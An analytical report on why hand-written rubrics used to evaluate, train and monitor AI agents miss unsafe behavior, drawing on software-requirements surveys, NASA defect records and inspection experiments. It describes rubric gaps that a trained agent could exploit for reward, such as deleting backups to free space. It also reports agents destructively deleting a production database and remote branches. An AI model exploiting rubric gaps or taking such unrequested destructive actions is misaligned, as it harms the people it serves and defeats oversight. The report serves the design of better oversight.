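# The cost and incompleteness of hand-written oversight rubrics for AI agents

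## What an oversight rubric is and how unsafe behavior can escape it

An oversight rubric is a list of written criteria that a person or an AI model uses to judge what an AI agent did. The idea comes from education, where teachers grade essays against stated points instead of by overall impression. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines rubrics by four properties: the criteria are explicit, they have a stated structure, each one stands on its own, and independent judges can check them and get the same result.

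An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. It runs code, sends messages or changes files, then checks the result and continues. A run is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and their effects (papers often call this a "trajectory" or "transcript"). The record includes effects because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight, though only the airline's database shows whether the reservation exists. A criterion is one item of the rubric, usually a yes-or-no question, and the judge is the person or model that applies it.

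Developers use rubrics to evaluate agents, train them and monitor them at work. In evaluation, they grade an agent's runs on set tasks. Anthropic's guide gives an example of a test for a customer-support agent in which a model judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly, while a program checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund under $100. OpenAI offers a tool that grades logged runs against criteria developers set.

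In training, the rubric score becomes the reward. The model attempts the same task several times, a judge scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the behavior in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. The practice has spread quickly since, and in *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) applied it to agent safety. Their rubrics cover the whole run: which tools the agent chose, what it passed to them, what it finally told the user, and whether it was helpful.

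In deployment, a judge flags or blocks unsafe behavior while the agent works for real users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for the company's coding agent. Before the agent takes an action that could do real damage, a second model checks it against more than twenty default rules, which cover actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage or disabling logs. This judge evaluates single actions instead of finished runs. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the system now runs by default on several of the product's plans.

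### The standard score

Suppose a company tells an agent to clear old files out of its cloud storage, and someone there writes the following rubric.

| Short name | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Space | The agent frees at least 2 terabytes | 3 |
| Recent files | The agent deletes no file that anyone opened in the past 90 days | 5 |
| Asking | The agent asks before risky actions | 4 |
| Data | The agent sends no company data outside the company's account | 5 |
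| List | The agent ends with an accurate list of what it deleted | 3 |

The usual score, in the form that Gunjal and colleagues give, is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the run satisfies the criterion and 0 otherwise. The weights in the table add up to 20. A run that satisfies everything except the list criterion scores 17/20, or 0.85.

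In one worse run, the agent does everything well except that it copies a folder of company data to an outside service, and it scores 15/20 = 0.75. In another, the agent frees too little space and writes a sloppy list but harms nobody, and it scores 14/20 = 0.70. The run that leaked data scores higher than the harmless one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls it compensation when easy criteria make up for a failed critical one in a summed score.

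Changing how the formula handles bad conduct does not necessarily correct the ranking. Gunjal and colleagues word pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), as the table does. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights for undesirable conduct and gives credit for its absence, so the leak still scores 0.75. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts the penalty, divides by the positive weights alone and clips the result to between 0 and 1. With the data criterion as a penalty, the leak still wrongly scores higher than the lazy run, at 10/15 = 0.67 compared with 9/15 = 0.60.

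Loye and colleagues deal with this by making some criteria non-negotiable. A run that breaks one receives a penalty score for that whole part of the rubric, whatever else it did well. This report assumes from here on that the storage company does something similar and flags every run that fails the recent-files, asking or data criterion, regardless of the total. If an unsafe run still gets through, the cause is therefore something other than how the scores are added up.

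### Omission, ambiguity and judge error

The agent finds a 2.4-terabyte folder that nobody has opened for eight months. It lists the folder with sixty others, asks an employee for permission to delete them all, gets it, deletes them and accurately reports what it did. The run scores 20 out of 20 even though the folder held the only backup of the customer database.

This failure is an omission, meaning that no criterion covers it. The rubric's author didn't think to require that another copy exist, so even a perfect judge would pass the run. If the agent had not asked for the employee's approval, a judge might have caught the run by luck under the criterion that requires asking.

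Something similar happened to PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and all volume-level backups in a single call to the cloud provider. PC Gamer added that the agent had run into a credential problem during a routine task in a test environment, and that the incident ended well with the provider's help. A rule against deleting backups would in principle cover this case, but to apply it before the call went out, a judge would have had to know that deleting the database also deleted the backups.

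When a rubric is ambiguous, it does contain a relevant criterion, but competent readers can disagree about how it applies without misreading it. Suppose the agent empties the storage system's recycle bin without asking, so nobody can restore the deleted files. One reader fails the run because they consider permanent deletion plainly a "risky action", while another passes it because the company ordered the deletions. The user's instruction can also be ambiguous. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent deleted branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only the local ones.

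Judge error occurs when the rubric contains a clear criterion but the judge reaches the wrong verdict on it. For example, suppose the rubric forbids deleting recently used files, and the agent deletes a spreadsheet that an accountant opened last week. The record includes the access date, but it also lists four thousand other deletions, and the judge overlooks the date and marks the criterion as satisfied.

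Each of these failures needs a different fix. A stronger judge, for example, would not help with the lost backup. An omission needs a new criterion, an ambiguity needs clearer wording, and a judge error needs a better judge or, for a mechanical check such as a date, a few lines of code. Loye and colleagues use programs to check every criterion except whether the agent refused.

Mahmoud and colleagues make a similar distinction using two comparisons. First, they compare the training judge with stronger judges that use the same rubric on the same responses. This isolates what they call verifier failure, which is close to what this report calls judge error. Second, they compare strong judges with the rubric to strong judges without it, which reveals "rubric-design limitations". This category is broader than omission because it also includes badly chosen weights.

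### Missed share and uncovered share

The missed share is the fraction of unsafe runs that oversight fails to flag, for any reason. The uncovered share is the fraction of unsafe runs that would go unflagged even if the judge applied every criterion correctly, because no criterion names the failure. Missing criteria count toward both shares, while judge errors count only toward the missed share.

Neither fraction means much without its unit. Suppose the storage agent completes a thousand runs, and a thorough investigation afterwards finds twenty of them unsafe:

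| What the agent did | Unsafe runs | Flagged | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a recently opened file | 10 | 8 | $10,000 |
| Sent data outside the account | 4 | 4 | $50,000 |
| Emptied the recycle bin without asking | 4 | 0 | $40,000 |
| Deleted the only backup | 2 | 0 | $400,000 |

For the same rubric, judge and runs, the missed and uncovered shares depend on whether we count runs, kinds of failure or money. Oversight missed 8 of the 20 runs (40%), and 2 of the 20 (10%) were outside the rubric. It never caught two of the four kinds of failure (50%), and one of the four (25%) was outside the rubric. If runs in the same row cause equal harm, the missed share is 88% of the money and the uncovered share is 80%.

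The percentage of kinds covered is the least stable of these measures, since anyone can split "deleted the only backup" into database backups, legal archives and so on, and each split changes the percentage. The figures also depend on how ambiguous criteria are read, so a report should give the results for both readings. The figures above assume that "risky actions" includes emptying the recycle bin. If it doesn't, no criterion covers that failure, and the uncovered share rises to 30% of runs, 50% of kinds and 88% of harm.

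Anthropic's account of auto mode uses a missed share measured over actions, the false-negative rate, which it defines as the fraction of dangerous actions that the judge lets through. Calculating any missed share requires the total number of unsafe cases, including those oversight never noticed, so someone has to find the unnoticed cases without the rubric or estimate their number statistically.

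### How far the comparison with software requirements goes

Software engineers have worked on a version of this problem for much longer. A requirement states what a system must or must not do, and people write it before or while they build the system. People who write requirements, like those who write rubrics, write in advance and in ordinary language about situations they can only partly foresee.

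In *Modeling Missing Requirements*, Wayne distinguishes mistakes in code, designs that do not meet the requirements, and requirements that were not what the client wanted. He is most interested in cases the rules miss, which he calls "emergent ambiguity". This is close to omission in the sense used here. His example is a programming exercise about an inn's stock. Under one rule, aged brie gains quality over time, and under another, goods past their sell-by date lose quality twice as fast. It is unclear what should happen to brie past its date, and Wayne lists several plausible answers.

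His remedy is a decision table with a row for every combination of conditions, so that an empty row exposes a gap and the client can fill it. The storage company could do the same, for example by sorting files by age and owner. But the table can't reveal a missing column, which is a condition nobody thought to include. Unless somebody adds "is this the only copy?" as a condition, no row will distinguish the backup from other files.

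The comparison is weaker in two respects. A builder who notices the gap about the brie can ask, and in Wayne's account the client decides. A judge scoring thousands of runs during training usually has nobody to ask and gives a verdict anyway.

The other weakness is more serious. Builders use a requirement as a guide to what to make, but a model in training learns to satisfy the rubric itself. As Mahmoud and colleagues put it, training optimizes the model to pass the rubric under the training judge, not to meet the aim that the rubric approximates. Freeing two terabytes earns the storage agent 3 points, and backups are very large and rarely opened, so deleting them is about the easiest way to earn those points without touching a recent file. An omission that might have stayed harmless for years in a requirements document now gives the agent an easy way to earn reward. Rates of missing requirements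 in software could therefore understate the damage from missing criteria in training. The comparison holds up better for evaluation and deployment, where nobody trains the agent against the rubric.

### Broad and specific criteria

The storage company could close every gap by adding one criterion: "The agent causes no serious harm." The uncovered share would then be zero by definition, because this criterion covers the lost backup and everything else anyone might think of later.

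The missed share may barely change. The judge now has to work out, from a folder name and a size, that this was a backup, that no other copy existed and that the company would need it. If the judge fails to, the loss is recorded as judge error instead of omission, but the customer database is still gone. Judges will also disagree about what counts as "serious". A useful test from Anthropic's guide is whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict, and the guide warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent verdicts. The 90-day criterion passes that test easily. A low uncovered share is therefore easy to obtain and means little unless the missed share is reported with it.

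Specific criteria have the opposite fault, and they can also mark good conduct as a failure. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 once used a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking test. The model got the customer a better result but failed the test as written.

Some designs combine specific rules with broader ones. Auto mode adds a general presumption that any action the agent chose on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This covers actions nobody listed, but it also stops some harmless ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria and gives each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care in a medical rubric, that voids the group's credit whatever else the response contains, though a person or model still has to come up with the clause.

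Fixed rubrics also have a theoretical limit. Chen and colleagues describe a proof, from the 2025 paper CARMO, that for any fixed, finite set of criteria there is some true objective with which the rubric's scores do not correlate at all. So no single list can work for every purpose, but we would need evidence beyond the proof to know how much a careful list for one storage agent leaves out.

### The questions for the evidence

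No published study appears to have directly measured what share of unsafe agent behavior falls outside a rubric, so this report relies on related evidence. It examines how often software failures trace back to something nobody wrote down, and whether careful readers notice such gaps when they look for them. It also examines what it costs to have experts write and maintain a rubric, how much auditors then find missing or unclear, and whether a model trained against an incomplete rubric drifts toward behavior the rubric doesn't cover. Another question is how much of the unsafe behavior in actual agent runs falls under no existing criterion, counted by runs, kinds or harm. Models can write criteria far more cheaply than people can, but if they tend to leave out the same things, a second model's list adds less than it seems to. The report therefore also considers whether the overlap between independent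 searches can show how much all of them missed.

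## Surveys and defect records from software projects

Researchers have surveyed software companies about how often requirements go missing and have read the defect reports that projects file during testing and operation. The surveys cover hundreds of companies but collect opinions. The defect reports describe particular failures in detail, though the most useful ones concern a few spacecraft.

### What companies report

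*Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analyzes the 2014–2015 round of NaPiRE, a survey that researchers planned to repeat every two years in several countries. The researchers invited one representative per company, or per business unit in some large companies, and let them answer anonymously. Of the 354 organizations in ten countries that agreed to take part, 228 finished the questionnaire. Respondents chose the five most critical problems in their experience from a list of 21 found in earlier studies, and said which of the five they considered a major cause of project failure.

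The most common choice was "incomplete and/or hidden requirements", with 109 companies (48%). A hidden requirement is one that somebody relies on but nobody has written down. If every company had picked five problems at random, each problem would have drawn about 24%. Seventy-six companies (33%) chose requirements so abstract that they allow several interpretations. When the researchers split the companies by size and by whether they planned everything in advance or worked in short cycles, incomplete or hidden requirements ranked among the top three problems in every group, although one group had only four companies.

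Fewer companies blamed missing requirements for an actual failure. Of the 109 that chose the problem, 43 (39%) called it a major cause of project failure, or 19% of the whole sample. Among companies that chose the other problems, a higher share blamed poor communication with the customer (45 of 93) and goals that kept changing (39 of 76).

In *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements*, Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues (2016) studied the causes of missing requirements that respondents in Austria and Brazil gave in their own words. These 88 companies are part of the 228. Nine of the 14 Austrian companies and 31 of the 74 Brazilian ones had put missing requirements among their top five problems. Of those 31 Brazilian companies, 27 named causes, which the researchers sorted into 18 kinds. The most frequent were unqualified or inexperienced staff, missing knowledge of the customer's field,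 unclear business needs and "poorly defined requirements", the last of which comes close to restating the problem. All seven Austrian causes are also on the Brazilian list. In the full international sample, weak qualifications and lack of experience again came first, but each made up only about 9% of the causes named, so no single remedy would remove most of the problem. Respondents suggested prototypes, checklists and having testers examine the requirements, but nobody measured whether these worked.

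The survey is evidence that missing requirements are a common complaint. It doesn't measure how many requirements any project was missing, since a respondent who chose the problem may have had one serious gap in mind or many. Respondents could also report only the gaps that had been discovered. The largest group of answers came from Brazil, where nearly half of the respondents who stated their role were project managers. Customers or programmers might have ranked the same problems differently.

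Older discussions of failed software projects often rely on the Standish Group's *Chaos Report*, a 1994 survey that still circulates in a 2014 reprint. It classed 16.2% of projects as successful, 52.7% as "challenged" and 31.1% as canceled, and attributed many of the failures to causes such as missing user involvement. Its most famous number is an average cost overrun of 189%. In *How large are software cost overruns?*, Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold (2006) compared that number with figures from other surveys. Later figures, including Standish's own, were much lower. They argue that there are reasons to doubt the 1994 number itself, although companies might have become far better at estimating within ten years.

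A second dispute concerns what "success" means. Standish counts a project as successful if it meets its original forecasts of time, cost and features, so a company that pads its budgets will look better than one that estimates honestly. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects and found that the resulting figures did not reflect what had happened in the projects. They call the averages meaningless because each organization's forecasts carry an unknown bias. Méndez Fernández and colleagues likewise say the Chaos survey has serious design flaws. The survey's figures therefore give no usable estimate of how often missing requirements ruin a project.

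### Errors in the Voyager and Galileo software

People write defect reports just after seeing a specific failure, so the reports depend less on memory and general impressions than surveys do. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied the errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz classified errors as safety-related if their effects could be significant or catastrophic, and counted 87 for Voyager and 122 for Galileo.

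Lutz traced each error back in three steps. She first identified the fault in the program, such as a command that a hardware unit cannot handle. She then looked for the human error behind it, such as a programmer misunderstanding the unit's specification. Finally, she looked for what in the project had made the human error likely, perhaps that the systems engineers and the programmers rarely talked.

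Missing requirements are hard to see at the first step. The most common faults, 52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, were functions that the software had but performed wrongly. In other cases the software lacked an operation, often a check that incoming data was reasonable. A missing operation doesn't necessarily mean a missing requirement, because a programmer can leave out an operation that the requirements clearly call for, just as an agent can break a rule that its rubric contains.

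The second and third steps trace errors back to the requirements. Apart from interface faults, the main human error was failing to recognize or understand the requirements. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind, which are only some of the 209 errors. Lutz also found that safety-related errors tended to originate earlier in development than other errors, in the requirements rather than the design.

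By contrast, Lutz traced faults at interfaces, where one component passes data or commands to another, mostly to poor communication between teams and seldom to poor communication within a team. Programmers worked with incomplete information about how the hardware behaved. According to a later paper, *Specification and analysis of system level inter-component communication*, 20% to 35% of the safety-related errors in Lutz's data concerned the interfaces between software and hardware.

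Requirements faults do not dominate every defect record, however. NASA slides on software faults and fixes (2016) describe another set of change requests, in which coding, interface and integration faults were about as common as requirements and design faults, or more common. The share of faults attributed to missing requirements evidently varies between projects, and it also depends on how far back the investigator traces each fault. An investigator who stops at the first of Lutz's steps will record a coding fault even when the later steps would have led to a requirement that nobody wrote.

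### Requirements that surfaced in testing and after launch

The errors in Lutz's study were all found before the software flew. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, also studied software in operation, using reports from eight projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They read all 463 anomaly reports from the integration and system testing of the twin Mars Exploration Rover spacecraft. They also read nearly 200 anomaly reports from operation that seven other spacecraft projects had ranked as critical. An anomaly here is anything the engineers did not expect, even if the software behaved correctly.

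They classified each report by when the anomaly occurred, what triggered it, what the project fixed and what kind of fix it was. This let them separate cases where the project had to write a new requirement from cases where somebody had misunderstood an existing one.

| | Testing | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports examined | 463 | nearly 200 |
| Reports that led to a fix in the flight software | 218 | 44 |
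| Of these, reports with a missing or incomplete requirement | 46 (21%) | 11 (25%) |
| Further new requirements, handled by changing a procedure | 3 | 7 |

The two percentages are too close to show that missing requirements matter more in operation than in testing. The second is based on only 44 reports, so chance could have put it between about 15% and 39%. The operational reports were also all critical, while the testing reports were of every severity.

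One of the operational anomalies began when a project loaded software too early, into memory that was still in use. The spacecraft then performed a maneuver twice instead of once. The team investigated and recognized for the first time that it needed a requirement to prevent this configuration. It added a step to the operating procedures and did not change the flight software.

In another case, debris unexpectedly streamed out and temporarily blinded the spacecraft, which made it hard to determine the craft's position in space. The requirements had not covered such an event. The team wrote new ones and changed the flight software so that the craft could withstand similar events.

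The debris is typical of what surfaced after launch. Seven of the eleven new software requirements that arose in operation dealt with unusual events, and the other four compensated for hardware that had failed or degraded, such as a damaged solar array that could not deploy correctly. During testing, new requirements mostly came from subtle dependencies between software components or between software and hardware. For example, one component had to wait for a motor to finish its first move. Testing was likely to reveal such dependencies because integration is when the parts first run together, but it was much less likely to produce a rare event in space.

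Ordinary tests are also poor at catching missing requirements, because testers base many of those tests on the requirements. If no requirement mentions debris, nobody writes a test for it, and the software can pass every test without handling it.

Thirty-one of the testing reports were false alarms, in which the software behaved correctly and the tester had misunderstood the requirements. One tester expected a data channel to report a counter's current value, but it reported the highest value so far, which did not fall after a reset. A judge who fails a good run makes a similar mistake. Lutz and Mikulski recommend keeping such reports, since an operator may later make the same mistake with worse results. They also prefer building a new requirement into the software to asking people to follow a procedure, and several of the operational anomalies they studied involved procedures that people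 had not followed.

### Whether late fixes cost more

Many software engineers believe that a requirements error costs far more to fix late than early. If the same were true of rubrics, it would make sense to spend heavily on a complete list of criteria before using it. If late fixes are cheap, a company could start with a shorter list and add criteria as failures occur.

Late fixes are usually said to cost more because changing one sentence of a specification can force changes to hundreds of lines of code, along with tests and manuals. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reviews the evidence, most of which traces back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The book drew on large systems from the 1970s at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. Boehm's curve shows the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold before delivery on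 the larger projects, and less steeply on small ones. At later workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that a defect in a large project cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, to fix after delivery as early on.

Menzies and colleagues could not obtain the raw data behind these numbers. They found nine sources that support the effect with data from real projects, but other reports show much smaller increases. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, for example, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Much of the remaining literature repeats other publications. One 2004 report includes a table of nine "studies" of the effect. According to Menzies and colleagues, one of these uses real project data and four use fictitious examples.

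The researchers then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which it was removed. The researchers divided the time each review or test took by the number of defects fixed in it. The results for defects that arose in the requirements phase were as follows.

| When the team fixed the defect | Median minutes | Minutes at the 90th percentile |
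|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design review | 10 | 34 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The largest rise in median fix time anywhere in the data was threefold, for defects from the planning phase, which is far short of a hundredfold. The statistical test found no significant difference between any of these phases. Still, the medians for integration and system testing are about two to two and a half times the first median, and fix times varied so widely that the test could easily have missed a difference of that size. The study is good evidence against an enormous increase during development, but weaker evidence that there is no increase at all.

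The sample also limits the result. Most of the projects were small, with a median team of six and a median length of about two months, and all used a disciplined method that stresses early reviews. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the method. About a quarter of all fixes were simple changes to documentation. Most importantly, the data stop at delivery, which is where Toshiba and IBM reported their highest ratios. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies show steep increases well before delivery, so a strong effect should have appeared in the newer data too. That is a fair answer to Boehm's curve, but the study still did not measure the cost of fixes after delivery.

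They also surveyed practitioners about 11 common beliefs about software. Practitioners agreed most with the belief that requirements errors are cheapest to fix early and most expensive in production. Only 16 practitioners answered that question, but their confidence did not match the logs. This is a reason for caution with NaPiRE as well, which also depends on what practitioners believe.

A gap in an oversight rubric can be quick to fix even when the failure it allowed was severe. The storage company can add "the agent confirms that another copy exists" in a minute, whether or not the agent has already deleted the only backup of the customer database. Time logs like those in Menzies and colleagues' study would include that minute but not the lost database. A company that trained a model against the old rubric might also have to retrain it, a step with no close equivalent in these software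 projects. A short rubric that grows with experience therefore makes sense where failures are mild and reversible, but much less sense where the first failure could be a disaster.

### From recorded defects to unsafe runs

The 21% and 25% from the spacecraft are fractions of the anomaly reports that led to changes in flight software. Both concern systems that misbehaved because nobody had written down the right requirement. New requirements of either kind make up 11% of all 463 reports from testing and about 9% of the nearly 200 critical reports from operation. None of these percentages is a reliable first estimate of an uncovered share, because none is a fraction of unsafe runs. A missing requirement may lead to a single report before the team corrects it, while an agent that works for thousands of customers can repeat the same failure many times before anyone notices.

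The reports also leave out failures that nobody noticed. A team watching a spacecraft's data will notice a maneuver performed twice, but a deleted backup may go unnoticed until somebody needs it. Failures outside the requirements are probably harder to notice, because no test checks for them. If so, the recorded shares of these failures are too low. Experiments can avoid this problem by giving readers a document whose gaps the researchers already know.

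Even a complete record would not give an uncovered share that applies to agents, because that share depends on how often the system breaks the rules that do exist. In the storage company's thousand runs, 2 of the 20 unsafe ones, or 10%, were outside the rubric. If a better model stopped deleting recent files and sending data outside the account, six unsafe runs would remain, and the same two lost backups would make up 33% of them, even though the rubric was no worse. An agent that follows written rules more reliably than programmers implement requirements could therefore have a higher uncovered share than the spacecraft figures suggest, and a careless agent could have a lower one.

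Other findings apply better to agent rubrics. The spacecraft teams had specialist engineers and long testing periods, but still discovered critical requirements after launch. A company that writes a rubric in a few days should expect to discover critical criteria after deployment, so someone has to collect incidents and turn them into criteria for as long as the agent is in use. The most frequent causes in the NaPiRE answers also suggest that experienced people who know the agent's field should write those criteria.

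Interfaces are a sensible place to look first. An agent works almost entirely through tools that other people built, and whoever writes its rubric may know as little about them as Lutz's programmers knew about the hardware. The PocketOS deletion fits this pattern, since a single call to the cloud provider removed both the database and its backups. A rubric writer who knows only the company's software could easily miss that connection, but an engineer at the provider could point it out immediately.

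## Experiments on how readers find missing and ambiguous requirements

In review experiments, researchers give people a requirements document with known faults, including missing requirements, ambiguous ones and plain mistakes, and count what each reader misses. The detection rate is the fraction of known faults that a reader or team reports. It suggests how much a careful review of a rubric will catch before anyone uses it, but like the percentages from defect records, it is not an estimate of an uncovered share.

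### Nine teams and one document

Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, had nine teams independently inspect the same requirements document for a railroad traffic-control system. Martin and Tsai's *N-Fold inspection* had already proposed using several separate teams in this way. The main figures below come from *A Review of Software Inspections* by Porter, Siy and Votta (1995). The 27 participants were taking a graduate course in software engineering and worked in teams of three, which the researchers tried to match by experience. The document contained 99 planted faults.

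The average team found 35% of the faults. All nine teams together found 78%, so all 27 readers missed about 22 faults. No fault appeared on every team's list. The work took 324 person-hours, or 36 per team. A single team therefore spent about one person-hour per fault it found, while the nine together spent about four per distinct fault.

The results only partly support Schneider and colleagues' claim that separate teams do not duplicate each other's work. If the nine teams had worked independently and each had a 35% chance of finding any given fault, together they would have found about 98% of the faults (1 − 0.65⁹). They fell 20 points short, most likely because some faults are hard for almost everyone to find, so a ninth team tends to miss what the first eight missed.

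Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, ran similar experiments with much shorter documents. In a two-page description of a costume shop's information system, a single team of senior students found an average of 39% of 18 planted faults, and seven teams together found 83%. The figures for a three-page description of a missile launcher were 36% for one team and 76% for eight. Teams with 40 minutes did about as well as teams with 20. Experience mattered more than time. Eight teams of students who had taken only two basic programming courses together found 62% of the costume shop faults, compared with 83% for the seven senior teams.

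Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a simple formula to these results. It assumes that any one team has a 90% chance of finding the easiest fault, that this chance falls linearly to zero as faults get harder, and that the remaining faults will never be found, however many teams look. For senior students, about 20% of all faults were in this last group. With those values, the formula gives the following detection rates.

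| Teams | Faults found | Gain from the last team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | |
| 2 | 50% | 14 points |
| 3 | 58% | 8 points |
| 4 | 62% | 4 points |

A second independent reviewer should therefore add a lot to a rubric, and a fourth should add little. But the 20% limit applies only to reviewers like these. Someone with different knowledge might immediately find one of the "unfindable" faults, so it makes sense to choose a second reviewer whose background differs from the first's.

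### Checklists, scenarios and viewpoints

Reviewers may also overlap less if each looks for something different. Porter, Votta and Basili tested this in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (1995) with 48 graduate students in 16 teams of three. Each team inspected two specifications, one for a water-level monitor in a steam-generating system and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers searched the documents themselves and found 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, none of them planted. Team members read alone for up to two hours, then met to compile a joint list.

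Some readers received only a list of fault types. Others all used the same checklist of detailed questions taken from industry, such as whether the document clearly defines all interfaces. In the scenario teams, each member followed a different step-by-step procedure. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. These are the average detection rates per team:

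| Readers and document | Unguided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios did best in all four rows and checklists did worst, although each figure for the professionals is an average of only two teams. In the student experiment, readers using scenarios found more of the faults they were assigned to look for, such as missing functions, and no fewer of the others.

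Surprisingly, professionals found fewer faults than students. This may be because most of each specification was in a formal table notation and the students were taking a course in formal methods. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the comparison between groups.

In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues assigned readers viewpoints instead of fault types. Professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center read the requirements as a designer, a tester or a user of the planned system. Designers sketched a design, users wrote a manual, and testers wrote a test for every requirement. A tester who can't say what result a test should give has found a gap or an ambiguity in the requirements.

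On the first day, the developers read two documents with planted faults in their usual way, looking for kinds of problems that NASA had collected over the years. Two days later, they each learned one viewpoint and read two other documents. The researchers ran a pilot with 12 people and a second run with 14 others. They simulated teams by combining the separate findings of three readers afterwards and averaging over all possible trios.

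| Run and type of document | Usual method | Three viewpoints | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, general | 44% | 53% | 0.066 |
| Pilot, NASA | 30% | 31% | 0.43 |
| Second run, general | 48% | 62% | 0.0007 |
| Second run, NASA | 79% | 85% | 0.039 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect. The second run with general documents shows a convincing gain, but practice could explain part of it, because everyone used the new method last. Porter and Votta varied the order more and found no significant effect of practice in either group, which is somewhat reassuring.

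Detection rates also depend heavily on the circumstances. Between the runs on the NASA documents, Basili and colleagues shortened the documents, added training on similar ones and moved the readers from their offices to a classroom. The detection rate for the usual method rose from 30% to 79%, a far larger gain than any viewpoint added. Figures such as 35% or 62% are therefore not reliable estimates of what a review of a rubric will find.

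The advantage of assigned tasks over general questions held up better. The storage company could ask one reviewer to plan how to restore yesterday's data after the agent has finished, and another to describe a run that scores 20 out of 20 and still harms the company. The first reviewer would have to ask where the backups are. A checklist question such as "Have we covered data loss?" would probably get a yes, because the rubric already protects recent files. But someone has to choose the right tasks, and Porter and Votta estimated that their three scenarios addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered.

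### Whether reviewers should meet

Porter and Votta found that inspection meetings lost more known faults than they added, although many companies treat the meeting as the main step of an inspection because they expect people to find faults together that none of them found alone. They compared each reader's notes with the team's final list, and counted a fault as lost if a reader had written it down but the team left it off the list. Among the professionals, meetings added 5.0% of the known faults and lost 6.7%. Among the students, they added 3.9% and lost 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues sometimes talked the reader out of a fault, or that the reader could no longer reconstruct the problem.

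Other evidence on inspection meetings is less consistent. The review by Porter and colleagues describes 13 design inspections at AT&T in which meetings produced about 5% of the defects found. In more than 100 later code inspections at the same company, the average was 33%, and some meetings reached 80%. Because a meeting also gives people more time with the document, the researchers ran an experiment with 21 graduate students. After a first reading, some teams met, and in others each member reread the document alone. The teams that reread found more new defects and more defects in total. The experiment was small, but it suggests that some of what meetings appear to contribute comes from the extra time.

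In the code inspections, two separate pairs of reviewers also found more defects than one group of four did. But two people working separately found no more than one pair did, so splitting people up does not always help.

The sensible way to find a rubric's missing criteria is to have reviewers list them separately and to keep every suggestion until someone gives a reason to drop it. A meeting can still be useful for deciding what a disputed criterion should mean, but these experiments did not measure that.

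### Ambiguities that readers resolve without noticing

Readers often see only one meaning of an ambiguous sentence, so they don't know to ask about it. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, discuss a requirement to shut off the pumps if the water level in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". Because the level varies continually, this could refer to the mean level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives more weight to high values) or the minimum.

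The software engineers assumed the requirement meant the minimum water level and did not notice that they had made a choice. Under that reading, large, rapid waves can keep the pumps running when the water is dangerously high, because the level drops below 100 meters for a moment in every trough. Engineers in many other fields would have assumed the root mean square.

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*, Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues studied such silent choices in student teams. Each team received a nine-page document about the Tamagotchi, a toy that simulates a pet, and spent at least 100 hours turning it into a precise model in a specification language. The document had 57 known defects: 38 ambiguities, 13 cases of missing information and 6 contradictions. Teams could report any problem to the document's author,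 who played the customer and supplied an answer. At the end, the researchers went through all 57 defects with each team to check how the team had handled each one in its model.

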